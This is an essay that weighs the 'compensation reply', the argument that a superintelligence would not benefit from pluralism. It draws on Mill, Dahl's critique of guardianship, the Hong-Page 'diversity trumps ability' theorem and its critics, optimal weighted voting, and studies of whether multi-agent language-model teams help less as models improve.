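# Does the epistemic value of pluralism depend on the limits of human reasoners?

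## The compensation reply and the kinds of limit it refers to

Pluralism is an arrangement in which several independent parties form judgements, act on them and can contest one another's judgements. Examples include competing laboratories, rival newspapers and a parliament with an opposition. People defend such arrangements as fair or free, and also on the ground that many independent judges find truths and correct errors better than a single ruler does. Philosophers call this last benefit an epistemic advantage.

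The source of the advantage is disputed. The compensation reply to the pluralist is that pluralism only makes up for its participants' cognitive limits, so a sufficiently capable reasoner can do without it. On this view, people need one another's corrections only because each of them knows little, thinks slowly and makes mistakes. A superintelligence, meaning a reasoner far more capable than any human or human group at nearly all cognitive tasks, could therefore do alone what a whole society now does together.

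The classic statement of the pluralist case is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. Mill guessed that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter at all unless it is self-evident, and that the hundredth is only comparatively better. He thought human opinion was nonetheless fairly sound because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone is not enough, because somebody has to argue about what the facts mean. He concluded that people should rely on a judgement only while the means of correcting it remain available. He applied this even to Newton's physics, arguing that people could not be as sure of it as they are if nobody were allowed to question it.

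Mill also left room for the opposing view. He said the assurance he described was the only kind available to "a being with human faculties", and in the chapter on individuality he wrote that differences of opinion would stay valuable until people became far better at seeing every side of a question. This is an early form of the compensation reply, although Mill was thinking of people in general becoming more capable, not of one ruler surpassing the rest.

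### The reply, step by step

Suppose three clerks add up a shop's takings separately and compare totals. Where the totals differ, somebody has slipped, and the clerks go back and find the mistake. Replace the clerks with a calculator that never slips, and a second and third calculator are a waste of money. At full strength, the compensation reply extends this thought to everything that pluralism does for knowledge:

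1. Several independent people who judge, act and contest one another catch errors that any one of them would miss.
2. Every mechanism behind this advantage works by making up for some cognitive limit of the people involved. One of them lacks the time to examine everything, another lacks a fact that a neighbour has, a third clings to a favourite theory.
3. A superintelligence would not have these limits, or would have them to so small a degree that weaker reasoners could add nothing to its judgement.
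4. A mechanism that makes up for a limit brings no advantage to a reasoner without that limit.
5. Therefore a superintelligence would gain no epistemic advantage from pluralism.

Defenders of the reply can add that, under pluralism, independent parties duplicate work and take time to agree, and some of them act on mistaken judgements in the meantime. If pluralism loses its advantage but keeps these drawbacks, the single reasoner does better.

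The argument allows for a fallible superintelligence, provided that nobody else could catch the errors it still makes. Premises 2 and 3 are open to challenge. Premise 2 is a claim about every mechanism, so one mechanism that works in some other way would refute it, though this would not prove that pluralism's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Premise 3 depends on what counts as a cognitive limit, which people who make the argument seldom specify.

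### Three meanings of bounded rationality

Economists call the condition in premise 2 bounded rationality, which is reasoning under limits of information, time and computation. The term covers several ideas, and Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, uses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's division of them into three.

Herbert Simon, who introduced the term, studied how people decide under uncertainty, as opposed to risk. A lottery involves risk, because a ticket buyer can work out the odds. A firm deciding whether to launch a new kind of product faces uncertainty, since it cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach odds to them. Under uncertainty, people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, and settle for a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one. Gigerenzer, who follows Simon, argues that in an uncertain environment a simple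 rule that fits its surroundings can be more robust than an elaborate calculation, so slow thinking is not the only reason to use heuristics.

Many economists redefined the term as optimisation under constraints. Their decision-maker still maximises, but with a limited budget, a given technology and a limited capacity to think. Behavioural economists gave the term a third meaning, using it for a catalogue of biases, which are systematic departures from the rules of rational choice.

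The three limits differ greatly in how far AI could remove them. Davidson thinks AI will very likely resolve bounded rationality in the optimiser's sense, because more computing power relaxes constraints on thinking. He thinks AI could overcome bias in theory, but in practice AI systems have learned biases from their data. He cites a recruitment tool at Amazon that learned to favour men for technical jobs from ten years of mostly male CVs. He argues that AI resolves Simon's original problem only in part, and he uses this argument, along with Friedrich Hayek's, against central economic planning.

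Part of Davidson's case depends on the AI of his time, since he describes AI as software that learns patterns from past data and classes every existing system as narrow. A defender of the compensation reply can answer that a superintelligence would be nothing like that. This answer is weaker against Simon's own point, because uncertainty depends on the situation as well as on the mind. A better reasoner would turn some uncertainty into risk by finding regularities that people had missed. We don't know how much uncertainty would remain, but premise 3 assumes that it would be negligible.

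### Five limits and a test

Even the three meanings mix together limits that can come apart. It helps to distinguish five, and the shop's accounts can illustrate them all.

Computation is how many steps a reasoner can carry out in the time available, and how reliably. The clerks' mistakes in addition are failures of computation. Access to information is which evidence reaches the reasoner. If a receipt is in a drawer at another branch, even a clerk who calculates perfectly will get the wrong total. The hypothesis class is the set of accounts of the world that a reasoner gives any credence. Self-assessment is the ability to tell how far to trust one's own conclusions. A clerk who mistakes a badly written 7 for a 1 will probably misread it again when he checks, and become more confident in his answer. The last limit is motive. A clerk who steals from the till may add perfectly and still report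 a false total, so improving his arithmetic will not solve the problem. James Madison's case for having officeholders check one another was largely about motive.

The hypothesis class is the least familiar of these, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. A manager finds the till short three evenings in a row and considers two explanations. If the cashier is making honest slips, the till should be short on half of all evenings and over on the other half. If the cashier is stealing, it should be short on 80 per cent of them. The manager's credences before the evidence are the prior, say 0.5 for each explanation. Bayes' rule gives the credences after the evidence, the posterior: multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescale so that the results add up to one. If each evening is independent of the others, then

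P(theft | three short evenings) = (0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.80.

A manager who trusted the cashier and started with a prior of 0.1 for theft would end at about 0.31 on the same evidence, with equally correct arithmetic.

Now suppose the bank has been putting too few coins in its rolls. Neither manager gave that possibility any credence, and updating multiplies the prior, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A faster computer would reach 0.80 sooner but be no closer to the truth. Statisticians call it model misspecification when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class.

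Once the limits are separated, we can check the compensation reply piece by piece. In the removal test, we pick one mechanism by which pluralism supposedly helps, remove one kind of limit, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the advantage remains. If the clerks had no computational limits, comparing totals would be pointless, but a clerk at the other branch who has the missing receipt would be as useful as before.

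The test is somewhat artificial because limits interact. A reasoner with more computing power can consider more hypotheses, and can sometimes infer a missing fact from the facts it has. Any real superintelligence would also be finite, so pluralism's advantage might shrink without disappearing. Even if some advantage remains, it might not depend on humans, since other machines could supply the independent judgements, or one machine could run several critics inside itself.

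### Guardians, human and artificial

More than two thousand years ago, Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew best. The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, called this idea guardianship and examined it in decisions about nuclear weapons, where he thought the case for it looked strongest. He argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which he meant the will to pursue the common good, and he found the candidates lacking in all three.

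Dahl argued that weapons experts have no special competence in morals, and that their training may even weaken their moral judgment. Becoming expert in one thing means remaining ignorant of others. Experts also rely on non-technical assumptions about how the world works. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics using common sense foresaw trouble. The Soviet Union then did the same with its own missiles, and arms control became harder. Dahl thought experts were no more consistent than other people, and cited experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes against an epidemic expected to kill 600. Their choice changed with the wording of the options, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. On virtue, he pointed to the record of authoritarian governments, whose rulers abuse their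 power and whose subordinates distort what they report to their superiors.

These objections do not all apply equally to a superintelligence. It need not be a narrow specialist, and it could notice that two wordings describe the same choice. Distorted reports limit a ruler's access to information, and the ruler's own power causes them, so a more intelligent ruler would still face this problem, though it might be better at detecting lies. Virtue is a matter of motive, and greater capability does not obviously bring it.

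One of Dahl's cases is hard to place under any limit. In it, one strategy has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill virtually the whole American population. Another has a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl held that there can be no expert answer here. A superintelligence might estimate the probabilities more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk of annihilation to accept for a better chance of peace. Philosophers dispute whether that decision has a correct answer that a better reasoner could find.

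Dahl also argued that even under an ideal guardianship, only the guardians would have the freedom to take part in making the laws. A defender of the compensation reply can accept this, since it concerns freedom rather than error. Dahl returned to the subject in *Democracy and its critics* (1989), where one chapter covers guardianship and the next critiques it.

A superintelligence might appear to have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human elite could have. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, therefore asks whether the critique of guardianship depends on contingent human limits or on the structure of governing. His analysis leans towards structure. He argues that theories of legitimate government all presuppose cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar cognitive architectures. Citizens must be able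 to follow the reasons their rulers give, or at least to judge the rulers' track record.

Central banks are an example of how this works when the capability gap is bounded. Bankers know more than legislators, but legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others still function. Rost calls a gap radical once the overseers can no longer evaluate the agent independently, and he argues that the checks then fail together because they all depended on that ability. He assumes throughout that the agent at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so these failures do not come from bad motives.

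Much of this concerns legitimacy, and an illegitimate ruler can still be right. But Rost's analysis also bears on error correction, where it poses a problem for both sides. People ruled by a superintelligence might be unable to notice its errors, which is a reason to want independent checks, but the same inability would make them poorly suited to provide those checks. Rost acknowledges that parts of his analysis would change if several superintelligent systems with different objectives checked one another.

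Rost raises a related doubt about the work of Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who argues, partly from a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, that cognitively diverse groups outperform individual experts. He observes that her argument assumes a shared cognitive architecture. It does not address whether a diverse group of human minds would still outperform a mind of a different kind. This gap does not refute her argument, but a defender of the compensation reply would focus on it.

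### Limits of every finite reasoner

The pluralist can also answer that the relevant limits are not specific to humans. Zubčić (2020), in *Certain Fundamentals of the Design and Assessment of Social Epistemic Systems*, derives pluralism from the premise that the agents in any society are "epistemically suboptimal". He defines an agent as suboptimal if it cannot do all the work that would guarantee the correction of every flawed state of belief, and he applies this to all possible agents, including groups and machines. The compensation reply therefore cannot use his premise to argue that the case for pluralism would disappear if the agents improved. Even a superior expert AI would have a limited number of strategies for exploring a problem, however large that number, and could get stuck on a poor answer as any expert can.

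He lists five components of suboptimality. Agents follow norms that determine in advance what counts as evidence, they lack relevant data and concepts, their capacity for inference is limited, they cannot predict the future, and they tend to keep the strategies they already have. These limits make every judgement a kind of bet, so a society should hedge by letting people who follow different norms work on the same problem. If it gives all the work to the best experts, nobody is left to contest the conclusion they reach.

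The removal test gives different results for different components. More computing power directly reduces the limit on inference. It also weakens one of Zubčić's grounds for conservatism, that agents have trouble keeping track of one another's changing norms. Norms about what counts as evidence are closer to the hypothesis class, and faster computation does not obviously loosen them. Zubčić says that if agents could foresee the future, the whole study of how institutions produce knowledge would be essentially void. He therefore accepts a form of the compensation reply, but one that applies only to a reasoner he considers impossible.

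But Zubčić's standard is a guarantee that all errors will be corrected, which makes his conclusion easy to reach and rather weak. No finite reasoner can guarantee this, but it does not follow that adding a second reasoner would correct enough errors to justify the extra time and resources, particularly if the second is much less able. Zubčić gives a reason to doubt premise 3 in its absolute form, but his argument does not address the more modest form, in which the remaining limits are too small for weaker reasoners to help with.

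### Whether capability lies on one scale

"Vastly more capable" suggests a single scale with people low down and a superintelligence far above them. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, find researchers divided over whether such a scale exists. Those they call realists regard intelligence as one universal capacity. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for instance, defined the intelligence of an agent π as

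Υ(π) = Σ w<sub>μ</sub> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>,

where V is how well the agent does in an environment μ, w is the weight of that environment, and the sum runs over all environments. The formula gives every agent one number, and with it a place in a ranking.

Intelligence pluralists (the term here doesn't refer to social arrangements) deny that the environments can be added up in this way. Desert ants find their way home by keeping a running record of distance and direction, a method that works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. Pluralists think it makes no sense to ask whether the ant is a better or worse navigator than an animal that steers by landmarks, because the two face different problems. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if this position is taken all the way, every creature that survives in its niche counts as intelligent, and the word no longer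 distinguishes anything.

Defenders of the compensation reply do not need Legg and Hutter's formula. They can compare reasoners task by task, a middle position that the same paper describes, and say that a superintelligence beats people at nearly every task. But they also need to know which errors the superintelligence makes, and they cannot infer that from its better score. Suppose a machine gets 2 questions in 100 wrong and a person gets 20 wrong. If the person's errors include the machine's two, with the same wrong answers, then the two disagree on 18 questions and the machine is right on all of them, so the person contributes nothing. If the person's 20 errors are all on other questions, the two disagree on 22, and carefully rechecking those 22 could remove both of the machine's mistakes.

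## When one abler member makes the others redundant

The best-known mathematical argument for diverse groups also depends on whether a weaker reasoner goes wrong in different places from a stronger one. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem and can hire either 20 of the highest scorers or 20 people at random. They showed that the random 20 do better under certain conditions, one of which is that no applicant is too good at the problem. They summarised the result as "diversity trumps ability". Political theorists have used it to defend democracy against rule by experts, and lawyers have cited it in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

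### The Hong-Page theorem

The theorem is about agents searching for solutions to a problem. Each possible solution has a value, and exactly one has the highest value. An agent starts at some solution, uses its own method to look for better ones, moves when it finds one, and stops when it finds no further improvement. Its ability is the average value of the solutions where it stops, across all starting points. Agents cooperate by taking turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until they reach a solution that none of them can improve.

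Hong and Page made three main assumptions about the pool of agents:

- Difficulty: no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Diversity: for every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool would move on from it.
- Uniqueness: one agent is abler than all the others.

Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1 to 4. Agent P moves from 1 or 2 to 3 and stops there. Agent Q moves from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. A third agent, R, always reaches 4.

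| Start | P alone | Q alone | P and Q together | R alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.0 | 4 | 4 |

We can leave R out for now. P and Q satisfy all three assumptions. P is the better agent, but whenever it starts below 4 it ends at 3, where Q can help. A second copy of P would not help, because it would also stop at 3.

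The proof extends this idea to large groups. Ten agents drawn at random, with P and Q equally likely each time, include at least one of each with probability 511/512, so they almost always reach 4. The ablest ten of 1,000 agents drawn in the same way will all be copies of P, and together they score 3.25. In general, the chance that all members of a random group stop at the same inferior solution falls towards zero as the group grows. But as the pool grows, a group of its ablest members comes to consist of copies of a single agent, who by assumption sometimes fails.

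R scores 4 alone and 4 with P and Q, so P and Q contribute nothing when R is present. Under the removal test, the limit here is computation, and the advantage disappears without it. Hong and Page acknowledged this, writing that the difficulty assumption "simply necessitates the group setting". The University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, a news report on their earlier work, likewise presented diversity as the way boundedly rational people can still reach optimal decisions. Hong and Page therefore support the compensation reply as far as this theorem is concerned.

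### Near equals on a circle

Hong and Page also ran a computer experiment. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. An agent's method was a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which makes 1,320 possible agents. An agent with the list 1, 4, 11 looks one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same for four steps and eleven steps, and repeats the list until none of the three numbers leads to a higher value.

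Over 50 trials, the ten ablest agents working together averaged 92.56, and ten random agents averaged 94.53. With numbers up to 20 on the lists, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. The gap narrowed in groups of twenty, to 93.78 for the ablest agents and 94.72 for the random ones, because the twenty ablest agents were more varied than the ten ablest.

The individual scores matter more for the compensation reply. In a run that Hong and Page called representative, the best agent in the whole pool scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, so the experiment compared groups of near equals. Hong and Page also cited earlier work in which diverse groups tended to beat the best individual if their members were nearly as good. Neither finding covers the case where one member is far better than the rest.

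We can easily describe such a member, though. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that the best method in the experiment is simply to look at all 2,000 points and pick the highest. The highest of 2,000 random values averages about 99.95, well above anything the groups achieved, and a laptop would find it in a fraction of a second.

### Objections and repairs

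Thompson mainly criticized the theorem, which she showed to be false as Hong and Page had stated it. An agent can satisfy the diversity assumption by moving between two solutions of equal value, which improves nothing. In her example, three agents together do no better than the ablest one alone. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the theorem, but she thought the repaired version trivial, because if the whole pool together always succeeds and each member sometimes fails, the pool must beat any one member.

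She also objected to the hiring story. To illustrate the proof, she took six distinct agents and compared fifty random draws from them with the best fifty out of 10,000 draws, which are almost certainly fifty copies of one agent, and no employer faces that choice. The theorem also doesn't explain the experiment, because the experiment usually violates the diversity assumption. Any agent that lands on the second-highest point of the circle stops there unless the highest point is within reach. With a reach of 20 steps, the highest point is within reach on about one circle in a hundred.

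*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) lists eleven assumptions behind the theorem, while popular statements of it mention four. One of the eleven is that copies of an agent add nothing, so a million Einsteins do no better than one. Real copies could divide the work, or one could continue where another had given up. Romaniega also shows that the winning random group, once it is large enough, contains the ablest agent. Likewise, in the toy case, a hundred copies of Q without P score 3.0, which is less than P scores alone. The theorem compares the ablest agent alone with the same agent plus helpers, so "diversity trumps ability" is a misleading name for it.

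Romaniega then proves a rival theorem, in which ability trumps diversity. In his version, agents can block one another, and the more diverse group is very slightly less able. He uses the theorem to show that a small change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion, and he does not claim that the theorem itself has social relevance.

Kuehn (2017) defended Hong and Page in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calling Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though he found considerable value in her discussion of randomness. She had argued that the experiment shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. The groups she built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

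Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, blame Hong and Page's measure of diversity. It compared lists place by place, so 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 counted as completely different even though they contain the same numbers. Grim and colleagues instead measured coverage, which is how many of the available numbers appear on at least one of a group's lists. Groups with the greatest coverage clearly beat random groups. Singer's own paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), states the conclusion in its title.

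Grim and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random circles. The random group won 97.6 per cent of the time, averaging 94.82 against 92.53 for the nine ablest agents. But the ablest agents on a random circle are just lucky, because the heights of neighbouring points are unrelated and a list that works on one circle has no advantage on the next. An expert should be able to solve new problems of the same kind. To allow for this, they assigned random heights to only some of the points and joined them with straight lines. When the random heights were on average more than about four steps apart, the nine ablest agents beat the nine random ones, though only narrowly. An agent's score on one of these smoother circles also helped to predict its score on another.

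With random heights eight steps apart, the random groups regained the lead over the ablest agents once the lists could contain numbers up to 24, which gave agents a longer reach. Which group wins therefore depends on the problem and the methods available for solving it. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, are more sceptical and concluded after their own replication that models of this type cannot reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability.

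Even so, I think a solver who stops short of the best solution gains from anyone who can carry on from that point. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, calls this baton-passing. He accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases, but argues that baton-passing occurs more widely than the theorem suggests, even in bargaining between people who do not share values.

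### What Landemore's argument needs

Landemore, the political theorist whose assumption of a shared cognitive architecture Rost questioned, builds her case for democracy on this theorem. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can say in advance whose way of thinking will help. She argues that the easiest way to include the right perspective is to include everyone or, failing that, a random sample of citizens. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai describe how this line of work uses the theorem to model deliberation, and acknowledge that the theorem is more controversial than the older jury theorem about voting.

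Her use of the theorem works only if several things are true of politics. Even the ablest candidates for power must fail to find the best solution to some problems. Each time, some citizen must be able to improve on their solution, and the others must recognise the improvement. Citizens who cannot help must not make the result worse.

Romaniega criticises the last of these. Landemore expects deliberation to filter out bad contributions, so that uninformed participants delay the result without making it worse. The theorem cannot support that expectation, because it assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse. It also implies that a large enough random group always agrees on the best solution, but Landemore accepts that deliberation rarely ends in unanimity. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, adds that her approach underestimates the complexity of political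 problems. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, criticise the use of the model in debates about democracy and rule by experts.

The requirement that some citizen can improve on the ruler's solution would be hardest to meet if the ruler were superintelligent, and Rost's doubt applies here. Landemore's point about uncertainty would still have some force, since even a superintelligence might not foresee every problem. But it does not follow that a citizen could make progress where the superintelligence had stopped.

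### How many weak votes outweigh a strong one

In the Hong-Page model everyone can see that 4 is better than 3. Often a group can't check answers this way and must weigh its members' judgements against one another. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that a voter picks the correct one with probability *p*. Suppose also that the voters are independent, meaning that, given which option is correct, one voter's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's.

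Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing Group Judgmental Accuracy in the Presence of Interdependencies*, worked out the best way to combine such votes. Each voter should have the weight

w = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and the group should choose the option with the greater total weight.

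The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A voter who is right 60 per cent of the time is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to back an option if it is correct as if it is wrong, so each such vote multiplies the odds that the option is correct by 1.5. The vote of an expert who is right 99 per cent of the time multiplies them by 99. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the ordinary voter a weight of about 0.41 and the expert a weight of about 4.60.

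Eleven ordinary voters who all oppose the expert multiply the odds by about 86, less than the expert's 99, so with eleven or fewer the best rule is to follow the expert and ignore everyone else. Twelve multiply the odds by about 130, so a unanimous twelve should prevail, though the chance that they are right is still only 57 per cent. All twelve would oppose the expert in only about 4 decisions out of 100,000, and overruling the expert then would produce about five more correct decisions per million.

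If the expert is right 99.99 per cent of the time, it takes 23 unanimous voters to outweigh them, so a small group has almost nothing to offer such an expert. But the number of voters needed has less than doubled, while the expert's error rate has fallen a hundredfold. A larger crowd need not be unanimous, because its weight depends on the margin between the two sides. A thousand independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time would typically split about 600 to 400, and a margin of 200 would easily outweigh either expert. Only a voter who is never wrong has infinite weight and makes any number of others redundant. Whether a fallible expert makes the others redundant depends on the size of the crowd and on whether its members really are independent, which is a demanding condition.

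### Harder problems for abler solvers

The best rejoinder to the compensation reply starts from the fact that R solved the toy problem perfectly because the problem was tiny. A limit is a relation between a solver and a problem, so a more capable reasoner will also have limits, but on harder problems. Herbert Simon (1990), in *Invariants of Human Behavior*, compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the computational capacities of the actor. Noughts and crosses is hard for a small child and trivial for an adult, but chess is hard for both. Chess programs now beat every human player, yet nobody has solved the game from its opening position.

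Extra speed helps little with some problems. A van can visit 60 towns and return home in about 7 × 10<sup>79</sup> different orders. A machine that checked a billion billion orders every second would need more than 10<sup>54</sup> years to check them all. Clever methods skip most of the orders and have found the shortest routes through far more than 60 towns. But computer scientists know of no method guaranteed to work quickly on every map as the number of towns grows, and most suspect that none exists. A superintelligence would very probably face problems that satisfy the difficulty assumption.

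This refutes the claim that a superintelligence would have no computational limits that matter. It does not show that weaker participants could help, because the theorem also requires the diversity assumption. We can add a fifth solution, worth 5, to the toy problem. R still moves from 1, 2 or 3 to 4, but 4 is no longer the best solution, so the problem is now difficult for R. P and Q have the same moves as before, and neither can get from 4 to 5. R averages 4.2 over the five starting points, with or without P and Q on the team.

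Another member, W, can move only from 4 to 5. Alone, W averages 3.2, below P at 3.6 and Q at 3.4, so W would rank last of the three by ability. But W is the only one of them who helps R, and R and W together always reach 5. Hong and Page similarly concluded that a person's expected contribution depends on the methods their colleagues already have.

The circle experiment offers a less contrived case. An agent with all twelve numbers on its list would stop only at a point at least as high as each of the next twelve. None of the 1,320 original agents could move on from there, because each checks only three of those twelve points. The twelve-number agent would still be far from perfect. Twenty random agents nearly always have all twelve numbers between them, so their score of 94.72 is a rough guide to how it would do, compared with 99.95 for checking every point. An agent with the number 15 on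 its list could sometimes find a higher point where the twelve-number agent had stopped, even if it did badly alone.

So the rejoinder succeeds only if people have some moves that a superintelligence lacks. Zubčić's argument that even a superior AI has a finite number of strategies does not settle this, because a stronger agent can get stuck where weaker ones have nothing to add, as P and Q show. The coverage results of Grim and colleagues are more encouraging for the pluralist. Varied groups regained their lead as the stock of possible methods grew, and a hard problem may have more promising methods than even a superintelligence can try. But every agent in those simulations had only three numbers on its list, whereas a superintelligence could learn most of the methods that people have written down and try them itself. Experiments that team weaker AI models with stronger ones can test whether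 the weaker ones still contribute anything.

The value of a human suggestion also depends on what R could do with more time. The theorem assumes that adding copies of the same agent does not help, which is the assumption Romaniega criticised. If R can improve its route by searching longer, or by running a second copy of itself, a human suggestion has to beat what R would have found with the same resources. Suppose R examines a million routes a second and a person proposes one a minute. The person's route would have to be better than the best of R's next 60 million. That could happen if R's method never generates routes of that kind, but it is unlikely if the person searches the same way as R, only more slowly.

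Checking a proposed route is easy, however. R only has to add up the distances and discard the route if it is longer than the one it already has. On problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, a superintelligence could therefore consider weaker participants' suggestions with almost no effort, even if few were useful. But nobody can check in advance whether a treaty will keep the peace for fifty years. On that question R would have to treat a person's opinion as a vote, and if R were right 99.99 per cent of the time, it would usually be correct to ignore a lone dissenter who was right 60 per cent of the time.

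## Do teams of AI models help less as the models improve?

Researchers can run a rough version of the removal test on AI systems. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as web search. Developers sometimes give a task to a team of agents, which divide the work, criticise one another's drafts or vote. If the compensation reply is right, the team's lead over a single agent should shrink when a more capable model replaces the old one and the task and the team's organisation stay the same. The test is rough because a newer model usually knows more and reasons better, so several limits loosen at once.

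### Shrinking gains

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared teams with single agents on 15 datasets, including programming, mathematics and travel planning. They concluded that the benefit of teams shrinks as models improve. Their clearest evidence comes from using a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to repeat three tests that earlier researchers had run with ChatGPT. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

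| Test | ChatGPT, alone → team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone → team | Share of errors the team removed, ChatGPT → Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63% → 31% |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33% → 6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35% → 13% |

Some of this decline was unavoidable, since an agent that already scores 93.8 per cent cannot gain another eight points. But the share of errors that the team removed also fell by half or more in each test, so limited room for improvement explains only part of the decline.

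Other results in the same study fit the compensation reply less well. Gao and colleagues compared results question by question and found that with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team and the single agent both solved more questions than with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the number that only the team solved hardly changed. On AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians and the hardest mathematics set in the study, teams kept a consistent lead. We would expect this if limits depend on the problem as well as the solver. However, the AIME teams wrote 11 times as much text as the single agent and read 220 times as much, so the lead may have come from the extra work rather than the exchange of views.

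Teams also introduced errors. In one mathematics problem, a solver found the correct answer, 55. A second agent, assigned to summarise the round, reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the first solver switched to 28. In a programming task, the agents reviewing the code raised so many unnecessary special cases that the agent writing it failed.

### The 45 per cent threshold

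Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and five ways of organising the work:

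- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- Decentralised: the agents debate in rounds until they settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another.

The single-agent baseline is the score that one agent gets alone. The table compares it with the best and worst of the four team designs, averaged over the models. Changes are relative, so +80.8% on the finance tasks means the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

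| Benchmark | Single-agent baseline | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
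| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The financial questions are easy to divide, because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. PlanCraft tasks mostly have to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though finding the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents about the same total budget for reasoning, so every message between agents left less of the team's budget for the task.

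They then fitted an equation to predict the score of each configuration. It has 20 terms, and two of them produce the threshold for which the study is best known. Roughly,

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × baseline,

where the baseline is in standard deviations above or below its average. The effect is zero when the baseline is 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. Above that score, extra agents are predicted to do harm.

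The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it first appears. The coefficient of −0.236 has a p-value of 0.004 if the 260 configurations are treated as independent observations. But they come from only six benchmarks, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for that, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The other coefficient, 0.040, could easily be zero or negative, so the location of the crossing point is very uncertain. They call the saturation effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient they cite as surviving the stricter check is the one for the baseline itself. That coefficient is positive, which means that scores are higher on tasks a single agent does well, but it doesn't show that teams lose their advantage on those tasks.

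The equation also explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores on configurations held out from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A version that used only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent. With six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether teams fail because the single agent is already good or because the work is hard to divide. The rule did better at predicting simply whether the best team would beat the single agent. On the two benchmarks that involve software and command lines, it was right in 15 of 16 cases, though each case had only 20 tasks.

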